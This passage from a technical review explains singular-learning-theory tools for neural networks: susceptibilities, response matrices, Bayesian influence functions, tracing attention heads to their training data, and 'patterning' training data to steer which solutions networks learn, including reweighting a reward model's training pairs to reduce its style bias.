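A theoretical reason to expect some resemblance is that the steps of stochastic gradient descent are noisy, like those of the sampler that estimates the LLC. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the two processes would match if the noise were equally strong in all directions and did not change as the weights moved. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the strength of the noise, or "temperature", is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size and the number of examples. More noise makes small differences in loss matter less,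 so volume matters more. This could explain why higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower LLCs.

Real training meets these conditions only partly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, point out that earlier proofs assumed bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks generally don't have. Their theory covers late training with large batches and allows for flatter minima. It predicts that within a small region the weights follow a modified version of the posterior, limited to the places training can reach. The seed could then decide which basin a run enters, and something like the posterior could describe its movements there.

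Other theorists are more sceptical. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) argues that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient descent to prefer the solutions that singular learning theory favours. The theory describes what happens as the amount of data grows, whereas training takes small steps on a fixed data set. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a sampler with even the slightest noise can leave any local minimum if it runs long enough, but training without noise can stay stuck in one forever.

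The best-known experimental support comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, stopping each run when it had fitted all 10,000 training images. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. Of the about $10^{30}$ possible ways to label those images, a few tens accounted for 90% of the runs. The same few accounted for 90% of the posterior probability, and each one's probability under gradient descent was usually within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the posterior. Results were similar for other architectures, data sets and training methods.

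This is strong evidence for wide networks on ordinary test data, but weaker evidence for unfamiliar inputs, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. Mingard and colleagues also calculated the posterior from the limit of infinitely wide networks, where a fixed kernel describes the network, so they did not test how the posterior behaves when features adapt to the data.

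### Fitting the data by guessing

A more direct test replaces gradient descent with guessing. Researchers choose weights at random until a network fits the training data, then measure how well it generalises. If networks found this way do as well as trained ones, the volume of good solutions is enough to explain generalisation. The claim that volume is enough is called the volume hypothesis.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein found that guessed networks generalised worse than trained ones. Making networks wider improved the trained ones but hardly affected the guessed ones, so gradient descent must contribute a bias. Making them deeper harmed both kinds, which suggests that the architecture is the cause. But guessing is so slow that these experiments used at most 32 training examples. A study by Yang and colleagues used larger data sets, and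 its results supported the volume hypothesis.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that data set size explains the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over a typical setting that fits the training data perfectly generally shrank as the number of images grew. This is encouraging for the Bayesian account because real data sets are far larger, but real networks also differ greatly from the ones they studied.

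Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for a simplified model, guessing generalises better as depth increases, but not as width increases. Even where guessing works, large volume only partly explains why. Pakman and colleagues note that whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data, so one still has to explain why the solutions with the most volume suit those data. They consider a bias towards simple functions the more basic fact.

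### Other explanations of simplicity bias

If networks do favour simple solutions, the cause could be the architecture, the training method or the data. Mingard and colleagues attribute the preference mostly to the architecture. Choosing weights at random already produces simple functions far more often than complex ones, and fitting the training data only removes the functions that don't match it.

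Others emphasise the path that gradient descent takes. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) recounts proofs that gradient descent on certain classification problems selects the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, although the loss does not explicitly require this. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) shows that linear networks of several designs can start as the same function and then follow different paths during training.

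The earlier model trained on the input (2,1) with target 5 shows why the training path can matter. In both the ordinary linear version and the version where each weight is a product of two parameters, every exact fit has an LLC of 1/2, because only one direction in weight space affects the loss. The LLC therefore doesn't distinguish between these fits. Yet ordinary gradient descent, sign descent and the product version with small starting weights led to different predictions at (0,1).

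Changing the training method can also weaken the bias towards simple solutions, and this can improve generalisation. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proves that sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent designed to find flat regions of the loss, has less simplicity bias than gradient descent when training transformers. The paper identifies this as a main reason why the resulting models generalise better.

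Qin and colleagues place more weight on the data, arguing that the training sentences determine which rule is simpler for the model. They are responding to a Bayesian analysis in which Ahuja and colleagues argued that transformers learn the main-clause rule because it gives a simpler description of English. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the models learn the first-auxiliary rule earlier, or why results differ between seeds. Their view is consistent with singular learning theory, since the LLC also depends on the data. The theory could also explain why models learn the main-clause rule later, but only if that rule were more complex and more accurate than the first-auxiliary rule, whereas Ahuja and colleagues considered it simpler.

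## How does a change in the data alter a network's internal parts?

Since the LLC depends on the data, a shift in the training data should also affect the network's parts. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect with a method borrowed from physics, instead of retraining the network on many altered data sets and inspecting every result. Physicists apply a weak magnetic field to a material and measure how strongly it becomes magnetised. The material's susceptibility is the size of this response relative to the field. For a neural network, a small shift in the training distribution takes the place of the field.

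### Susceptibility

Let $q$ be the training distribution and $q'$ another source, such as one that produces only computer code. Mix a small share $h$ of the second into the first:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

The loss on this mixture is $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on $q'$ minus the loss on $q$. Now choose a property $m(w)$ that one can calculate from the network's weights, and write $\langle m\rangle_h$ for its average over the posterior for the mixed data. The susceptibility of $m$ to this shift is

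$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle m\rangle_h}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the posterior favours low loss.

This definition seems to require the posterior for the new data, but the old one is enough. Adding $h\,\Delta L$ to the loss multiplies the probability density at each $w$ by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$, which is about $1 - n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)$ when $h$ is small. The probabilities must still add up to one, and rescaling them changes this factor to $1 - n\beta h\,(\Delta L(w) - \langle\Delta L\rangle)$. The average of $m$ therefore changes by $-n\beta h\,(\langle m\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle m\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle)$. Dividing by $n\beta h$ gives

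$$\chi = -\big(\langle m\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle m\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(m, \Delta L)$$

The covariance is positive if $m$ and $\Delta L$ tend to be high for the same weights. All the averages are now over the original posterior, so one can estimate a susceptibility without training on the shifted data. The sampler that estimates the LLC draws many settings of the weights near the trained ones, and one records $m$ and the two losses at each setting.

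The result holds in a model with a single weight. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$ on the original data and $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ on the new data, and $m$ is $w$ itself. The loss on the mixture is lowest at $w = h$, so the average of $w$ rises at a rate of 1 as $h$ increases, and the susceptibility is $1/(n\beta)$. Since $\Delta L = \tfrac12 - w$, the covariance formula gives $-\mathrm{Cov}(w, \tfrac12 - w)$, which is the variance of $w$ and also equals $1/(n\beta)$.

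To study one part of a network, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues let only that part's weights vary and take $m$ to be the resulting rise in the overall loss. The average of $m$ is closely related to an LLC for the part alone, so the susceptibility is roughly how fast the part's complexity changes as the data shift.

The smallest possible shift gives slightly more weight to a single token $y$ after a single context $x$. $\Delta L$ is then the loss on this token minus the average loss. If the susceptibility is below the head's average over tokens, changes to the head that harm the network overall also tend to make this token less probable, so the head probably helps to predict it. If the susceptibility is above that average, harmful changes tend to make the token more probable, so the head probably holds it back. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second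 suppression.

In theory, averaging these values over the tokens of a data set gives the susceptibility to that whole data set. Baker and colleagues checked this against direct estimates for mixtures with a 10% share of the new data, where the averages should be ten times as large as the direct estimates. The fitted ratio was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96. The two sets of estimates are therefore consistent, but both came from sampling around the trained network, so neither shows what retraining on the shifted data would do. That also depends on how closely training follows the posterior.

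### The response matrix

Measuring many susceptibilities gives a table, called the response matrix, with a row for each token or data set and a column for each part of the network. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each linking a pattern in the data to a group of network parts that respond to it together.

Here is an invented example with two heads:

| Kind of token | Head A | Head B |
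|---|---|---|
| End of a word | 4 | 2 |
| Repeated text | 2 | 4 |
| Start of a word | −3 | −3 |
| Space | −3 | −3 |

The table is the sum of two components. In the first, both heads have the value 3 for word endings and repeated text and −3 for the other two kinds. The second adds 1 to head A for word endings and subtracts 1 for repeated text, and does the reverse for head B. The first component accounts for 95% of the variation (72 of 76, the sum of the table's squared entries). Only the second, which accounts for the other 5%, shows that head A favours repeated text more than head B does.

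### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. It had learned to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen sources, including computer code, court opinions, emails and patents, and analysed the two layers separately.

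| Component | Variation explained (layer 1, layer 2) | Main contrast between tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34%, 99.14% | word endings, repeated text and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | all respond alike |
| Second | 1.83%, 0.39% | word endings against repeated text | induction circuit against all others |
| Third | 0.73%, 0.11% | partly closing brackets | partly heads that match brackets |

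An induction circuit continues repeated text. If "the cat" occurred earlier and the current token is "the", the circuit finds the earlier "the" and predicts "cat". In this network, the circuit consists of two induction heads in the second layer and three first-layer heads that supply them with information about the current and previous tokens. All five had positive values in the second component, and all the other heads had negative values. Judging by these signs, the circuit favours repeated text and the other heads suppress it. The same division of signs appeared in three more networks trained from different random seeds.

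The second component was small, but the first treats all the heads alike, so anyone looking for differences between heads would have started with the second. However, earlier studies had identified the circuit, so the researchers knew which heads to expect. The method therefore passed a test on a known structure, which is weaker evidence that it can interpret an unknown one.

The method's results matched those of ablation for the circuit but not for individual tokens. For the heads and data sets that Baker and colleagues compared, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with how much its loss changed when they disabled the head. Ablation removes the head altogether, while susceptibility depends on how small changes to the head's weights affect the loss on that token and the overall loss.

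The susceptibilities depended on context as well as on which token came next. In scientific papers, one head had mostly positive values for "to" as an English word and negative ones for "to" in the LaTeX command for an arrow. Another head's values differed between slashes in web addresses and slashes in phrases like "saving/committing".

### How the responses develop during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these responses through training in the same small transformer. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers plotted the tokens with UMAP, which tries to place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, and compared the plots from four stages between step 900 and step 49,900.

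At step 900, the map was long and thin and barely separated different kinds of token, because nearly all the variation was in the component that treats the heads alike. By the end of training, different kinds of token occupied different regions. Tokens from repeated text moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate protrusion, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin" and link to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces. The maps looked similar for all four seeds.

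Such maps can distort distances, so Wang and colleagues rely mainly on which points are close together, and support the maps with average susceptibilities for each kind of token. They also note that the spacing fin partly reflects how their program divides text into tokens, since it often leaves spaces separate instead of attaching them to words. Dividing the text differently might make the fin less prominent.

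### Clusters of tokens with a common cause

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, explain why tokens should form groups at all. They begin with a table of how often each token follows each context in the data, and apply singular value decomposition to that table. The resulting patterns, called modes, belong to the data alone. The susceptibility vector of a token, which lists its value for every part of the network, is then

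$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

Here $\alpha$ labels a pattern of contexts and $\beta$ labels a pattern of next tokens. The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much this pair accounts for $y$ following $x$ in the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the network's response to the pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero.

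For example, suppose some sentences are always followed by a capitalised word, others always by a line break, and a third kind equally often by either. The data contain two modes, one for what the two continuations have in common and one for the contrast between them. Sentences of the third kind don't contribute to the contrast mode. Capitalised words and line breaks get different susceptibilities if the network has learned the contrast, but their susceptibilities can be similar if it hasn't, even though the data distinguish them.

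Nobody can calculate the modes of ordinary text, because that would require the exact probability of every token after every context. Gordon and colleagues therefore looked for groups of tokens with similar responses and treated them as signs of modes. They measured the responses of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and found 510 groups with few links to tokens outside the group. One contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would". Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark emphasis belong to different groups. In most of a random sample of 30 groups, a single description fitted more than 90% of the tokens.

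The researchers repeated the measurements with ordinary random noise in the weights to test whether the posterior matters. They still found 288 groups, but these were smaller on average and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. So sampling according to the loss adds information, although simple noise also recovers a good deal of structure.

### What does a match with sparse autoencoders prove?

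Gordon and colleagues then compared their groups with features that sparse autoencoders find in activations. No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so they used ones trained on three layers of Pythia-70M. They took up to 30 tokens from each group, with the surrounding text. A feature matched the group if, in at least 80% of these texts, its activity at the chosen token was in the top tenth for the passage. Of the 510 groups, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Most matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other groups, so they weren't just active everywhere.

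The match is between sets of tokens. It shows that a pattern that affects how one network responds to changes in its weights also affects the activations of another. It doesn't show that the two networks compute anything the same way, or that a feature and a group of responding heads are the same mechanism. Both models were trained on the Pile, which may be enough to explain the agreement. Many groups consist of a single token in a particular role, such as an opening bracket after a function name. There are nearly 100,000 features to choose from, so some matches may depend more on the token than on its role.

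An unmatched group is not necessarily an error either, because several autoencoder features are usually active on the same token, while each token belongs to at most one group. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 50.8% and claim only that the methods are consistent. The comparison is still useful because the two methods start from different measurements and could have disagreed almost completely.

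### From small models to larger ones

When Gordon and colleagues looked for new groups in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they found only 241 to 358 in each, compared with 510 in the smallest model. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so the decline is probably due to the method. The researchers suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, and that distances become less informative with more parts. The 510 groups from the smallest model were still more cohesive than random groups when measured with the larger models' susceptibilities. This suggests that larger models respond to many of the same patterns, but it isn't evidence that the method finds the other patterns they have learned.

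The method is also expensive, because every part of the network needs its own set of samples. Following a model through training typically costs about as much as the training itself. Baker and colleagues report spending around $2,000 to measure all the heads of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters at one point in training, and $5,000 for the model with 1.4 billion. They expect the calculations to be affordable up to 10 billion parameters, but leave open whether the results will reveal the more complex structures in such models. The sampler's settings also affect the results in ways that researchers don't yet understand well.

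### Bayesian influence functions

The covariance formula works equally well if $m$ measures an output instead of an internal part. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take $m$ to be the loss on a test input and ask how it responds to extra weight on training example $i$. If the posterior uses the sum of the training losses $\ell_i$, the answer is

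$$\mathrm{BIF}_i = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, m)$$

Two examples therefore influence each other strongly if small changes in the weights tend to raise or lower their losses together. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, the covariance formula reduces to the ordinary influence function. The posterior there is approximately Gaussian with covariance matrix $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. For small changes in the weights, $\ell_i$ and $m$ change in proportion to their slopes, so the formula becomes $-\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$.

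In the earlier example with the data 2, 4 and 9, the estimate $\theta$ has posterior mean 5 and variance 1/3. Near 5, the loss on the 9 falls by 4 for each unit increase in $\theta$, so its covariance with $\theta$ is $-4/3$ and its Bayesian influence is $4/3$. Removing the 9 should therefore lower the estimate by about 1.33, the same as the ordinary method predicted.

The Bayesian version is still defined when the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse, as is usual in neural networks. It also accounts for curvature that the bowl-shaped approximation misses. In practice, Kreer and colleagues add a term that pulls the weights towards their trained values, which corresponds to the damping in ordinary influence functions.

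Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. It predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, and slightly better when the data sets were small. Both methods did better than TRAK, but the new method took about five times as long as EK-FAC. In a fine-tuning test with Pythia-14M it was less accurate than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. On the largest Pythia models they tried, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, because it doesn't need EK-FAC's time-consuming preparation. That comparison used only 400 training passages and 18 test inputs, and they didn't check accuracy because retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute.

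The samples also yield influences between individual tokens. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, "She" was strongly linked to the French "elle", and "3" to "three". Susceptibilities and Bayesian influences thus come from the same kind of sampling, but susceptibilities relate a training token to a part of the network, while Bayesian influences relate it to an output.

### Tracing an attention head to its training examples

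Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss the formation of circuits. To study it, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) moves the influence calculation to the part of training in which a circuit forms. The paper uses the ordinary formula, but takes the slopes and Hessian over only the weights of one attention head, and replaces the output with a measure $m$ of what that head does. For an induction head, $m$ is how much the head's output directly raises the scores of the tokens it should copy, measured on repeated random sequences of tokens. For a head that attends to the previous token, $m$ is the share of attention it gives to that token.

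Chen and colleagues trained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and saved them often enough to see when these heads emerged. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored the influence of all 1,024,000 samples from the 1,000 training steps in which the head developed. They then retrained the models with the most influential samples, about a tenth of the total, either removed or duplicated. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen samples.

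Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads develop sooner. Random changes of the same size had hardly any effect. The results held for both kinds of head in all four models. This is stronger evidence than a ranking alone because it shows that changing the identified data changes how the heads develop.

Many of the most influential samples for induction heads were highly repetitive: LaTeX, XML, computer code, database entries and even meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The measure $m$ itself uses repeated sequences, so the high scores for such text are unsurprising. The retraining shows that the scores also predict what happens with ordinary training text. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, but had much less effect on unrelated heads.

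As a further test, the researchers had a language model describe the recurring structures in the influential samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores by 10% to 16% by the end of the period they studied. This supports their view that the samples' repetitive form matters more than their subject matter.

Baker and colleagues had linked repeated text to the induction circuit in a different model, without retraining it. The retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues make it more plausible that this link reflects a causal effect of the data. These experiments don't test the susceptibilities themselves, because Chen and colleagues measured influence in another way and made changes much larger than an infinitesimal shift.

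Removing or duplicating the influential samples mostly changed how fast the heads formed, and the heads eventually reached similar scores either way. In the smallest model, the induction head's score still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during part of its development. Influential samples were also spread evenly through the training period, although the head's score rose abruptly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation from many samples, and that repetitive ones speed this up. Their results suggest that other data can replace the influential samples, although they call these samples necessary for the circuit's development.

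They also tested whether induction heads help a model learn from its context, by measuring how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the first 50. This gap grew faster when they duplicated the influential samples and more slowly when they removed them, as did the induction scores. They regard this as causal evidence that the heads produce the ability. However, repetitive text might also improve the use of context through other parts of the network, and they acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

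Calculating the influences took 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest Pythia model and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. Retraining a model of that size would have taken too much compute, so for OLMo the researchers could only inspect the samples that ranked highest. The calculation also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a sample helps an induction head by improving an earlier head that supplies it with information. This omission may matter more in larger models. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head largely lost its induction behaviour after a change in the data, and other heads appeared to take over its role. Tracking a single head therefore may not show what happens to the mechanism it belongs to.

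## Can training data be chosen to produce a wanted generalisation?

Researchers can use the response matrix to predict how a network's parts would change if the training data shifted slightly. In patterning, they instead decide how the parts should change, then use the same matrix to calculate a shift in the data that would cause that change.

### The patterning equation

Let $\mu$ be a list of measured properties of the network, such as the complexity of each attention head, and let $h$ list the extra weight given to each kind of data. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor, the response matrix $\chi$ connects them:

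$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

In the language of calculus, as Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, $\chi$ is the Jacobian, or table of slopes, of the map from data to structure. To find the data change, one has to solve this equation for $dh$. There are usually far more kinds of data than measured properties, so many solutions exist. Wang and Murfet take the smallest, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares, which a matrix called the pseudoinverse, $\chi^\dagger$, provides:

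$$dh = \chi^\dagger\, d\mu_{\text{target}} = \sum_{\sigma_\alpha > 0} \frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\,(u_\alpha \cdot d\mu_{\text{target}})\, v_\alpha$$

The sum comes from the singular value decomposition of $\chi$. Each mode of the decomposition links a data pattern $v_\alpha$ to a network pattern $u_\alpha$, and the singular value $\sigma_\alpha$ is the strength of that link. The formula splits the wanted change into these network patterns and shifts the data along the data pattern linked to each one. Because of the factor $1/\sigma_\alpha$, a weaker link requires a larger shift.

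Take an invented network with two attention heads, A and B, and training data made up of code and prose. The singular values are 2, for a mode that moves both heads together, and 0.5, for a mode that moves them apart:

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \chi^\dagger = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Wanted change (A, B) | Required change in data (code, prose) |
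|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (1.25, −0.75) |

The first two targets are equally large, but moving the heads apart takes four times as much change in the data as moving them in the same direction. Changing head A alone also takes a large change in the data, because it changes the difference between the heads.

Now add a head C that responds to neither code nor prose, so no mixture of the two can change it. If the target is to raise A and C by 1 each, the formula gives (1.25, −0.75) again, which raises only A. Some other kind of text might affect C, but the calculation can include that text only if someone has measured how the network responds to it.

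The induction circuit in Baker and colleagues' small language model belongs to a weak mode. Wang and Murfet report that this mode accounts for 2.2% of the variation in responses, while the first mode accounts for 95.8%. Variation is proportional to the square of the singular value, so a change along the weak mode needs a data shift about 6.5 times as large as an equal change along the first.

### Strengthening or suppressing the induction circuit

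Wang and Murfet first tried to control when this circuit forms. They targeted a single pattern $u_\alpha$, so the sum has only one term, and the solution is to reweight each token by its value in the matching data pattern. Tokens that continue repeated text have strongly negative values in that pattern.

The researchers scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps and retrained the network on it repeatedly, for up to about 20,000 steps. During retraining they multiplied each token's loss by a weight. Tokens that scored below −2 had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment, and tokens that scored above 0 always had a weight of 1. For scores in between, the weight changed gradually. They trained four models for each setting.

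With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner than usual and matched repeated text more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, removed influential samples and found that induction heads mostly recovered. The results may differ because more repetition was left in their training data. They removed samples from only one period of training, whereas a weight of 0 cancels the strongest repetitions throughout training.

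Suppressing repeated text also changed the heads' responses to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. On the original data, the model with normal weights had the lowest loss and the one with a weight of 0 had the highest. Some of this increase in loss is unavoidable, because a model that can't continue repeated text will predict ordinary text less well.

One could have guessed without any matrix that a network needs repeated text to learn to continue it, so the induction experiment is mainly a check that the calculation picks out sensible tokens. Measuring the responses took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet relied on guesses rather than the calculation. They replaced runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and the "spacing fin" in the map of token responses lost its shape. When they inserted long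 runs of closing curly brackets, a similar fin grew for brackets.

### Choosing between Equal-Count and Nested

The parentheses task is a harder test, because nobody can tell by looking which training strings favour which rule. Wang and Murfet tried to lower the LLC of the Nested solution and raise that of Equal-Count, which should make Nested more probable under the free energy formula.

The response matrix for this problem has two rows, one for each solution, and a column for each training string. Let $\chi^N_x$ and $\chi^{EQ}_x$ be the effects of extra weight on string $x$ on the complexity of Nested and Equal-Count. The pseudoinverse then gives

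$$dh_x \propto (a+b)\,\chi^{EQ}_x - (b+c)\,\chi^N_x$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the sums of the squares in the Nested and Equal-Count rows, and $b$ is the sum of the products of their entries. If $a$ and $c$ are equal, the change in weight is proportional to the gap $\chi^{EQ}_x - \chi^N_x$. So the way to favour Nested is to add strings that complicate Equal-Count more than they complicate Nested.

To find such strings, the researchers measured the effects of 1,024 training strings on 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They then compared the average for the three networks closest to Nested with the average for the three closest to Equal-Count. Two kinds of string stood out:

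- "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", complicate Nested more.
- "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and their paths spend at least as many steps below zero as above it. They complicate Equal-Count more.

The researchers wrote programs to generate more strings of each kind and substituted these for randomly chosen strings that both rules reject, rather than applying the calculated weights directly. They trained 100 networks on each version of the training set, using ten random seeds and ten orders of the data. On the held-out strings, OOD accuracy is 0 for a network that follows Equal-Count and 1 for one that follows Nested.

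| Training set | Make-up of the rejected strings | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0.5% almost nested, 4% almost equal | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | about 37% almost nested | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | about 70% almost equal | 0.497 |

Adding almost nested strings made all 100 networks follow Equal-Count. Adding almost equal strings moved more networks towards Nested but left the results mixed. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to almost equal strings already being fairly common.

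Almost nested strings are so rare in the original training set that they may not be why most networks trained on it favour Equal-Count. The researchers would have to remove these strings and retrain to find out, but they only added more.

### A prediction that failed

Wang and Murfet also used 15 of the existing networks to check whether the new data had changed the LLCs as intended. As predicted, the almost nested strings substantially raised the LLC only for networks that followed Nested.

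The almost equal strings lowered the LLC of every network, most of all for networks that followed Nested, whereas the researchers had predicted that they would raise the LLC of Equal-Count. The difference between the two solutions still shifted in Nested's favour, which is why retraining had the intended effect.

The researchers suggest that the linear approximation may have failed, because the matrix describes the effect of an infinitesimal shift and they had replaced most of the rejected strings. Their choice of strings may also have contributed. The strings with the most extreme values in this direction were properly nested, but the researchers couldn't see what else they had in common, so they used the almost equal strings, which were nearly as extreme. The first data set supports the whole chain of reasoning from measurement to behaviour, while the second supports only the link between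 the LLCs and the rule that networks learn.

Even so, the researchers changed how networks treat strings like "())(" without training on any such strings. They added only strings that both rules reject. A developer who can write out the problem cases with the right answers can add them to the training data, so patterning is most useful when those cases are unknown or hard to produce.

But the researchers did use the held-out strings to pick the six networks for their comparison. They needed networks that already generalised in the wanted way, and a test that could identify them. If no existing network showed the wanted behaviour, there would be no solution at which to measure the effects of the data.

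### Correcting a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger network, a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. The preferred answer is often the longer one, and reward models tend to exaggerate this pattern, generally scoring long, heavily formatted answers too highly.

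The benchmark RM-Bench measures the problem by presenting right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer has it in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. A model whose scores depended only on substance would do equally well on all three.

The researchers took the model's losses on these three groups as the properties to change. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses, then set a target of raising the Easy loss and lowering the other two. The weight of pair $j$ in retraining was

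$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^\dagger d\mu_{\text{target}})_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight came out negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. A more detailed version of the target used 15 losses, one for each combination of difficulty and subject area. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five seeds, on RM-Bench and on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

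| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Target with 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With the simpler target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. The model therefore relied less on style, but it became no better at recognising the right answer when the styles matched.

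It also became much worse at judging answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the Easy comparisons of these answers, where the right answer is to help, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Each weight belongs to a particular training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the improvement on Hard comparisons remained. The target with 15 losses almost avoided the fall, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped further.

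Weights calculated for this model also raised Hard accuracy in others. The gain was 16.0 points in a model with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, both from the same Gemma 2 family, but only 2.8 points in a Llama model. So the weights seem to reflect something about the data that holds for related models but not for all models.

The intervention was far too large for the linear approximation. The calculated changes in the losses were about as large as the losses, so Wang and colleagues treat the equation as giving only a direction, and they had to show by experiment that this direction was useful.

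Estimation is another difficulty. Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove that estimates of susceptibilities become accurate as the amount of data grows, but Wang and colleagues note that a good estimate of $\chi$ doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its pseudoinverse. In the example with two heads, estimating the weaker singular value as 0.25 instead of 0.5 would double the prescribed data shift along that mode. A standard remedy is to replace $1/\sigma$ with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ for a small constant $\lambda$, which keeps weak modes from dominating, but Wang and colleagues used $1/\sigma$.

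The evaluation was not fully independent either. The researchers took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

### How does patterning differ from ordinary data selection?

Developers already filter, add and reweight training data to improve a model's scores. Wang and Murfet say that patterning differs because it targets the mechanisms that form inside the network. In the parentheses task, for instance, choosing data to improve in-distribution accuracy can't favour one rule over the other.

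The distinction is less clear for the reward model, where the targets were benchmark losses. Wang and colleagues average these losses over many weight settings near the trained ones, and argue that the average reflects how the model computes its scores. But they accept that their method can also be described as data selection using a Bayesian influence function.

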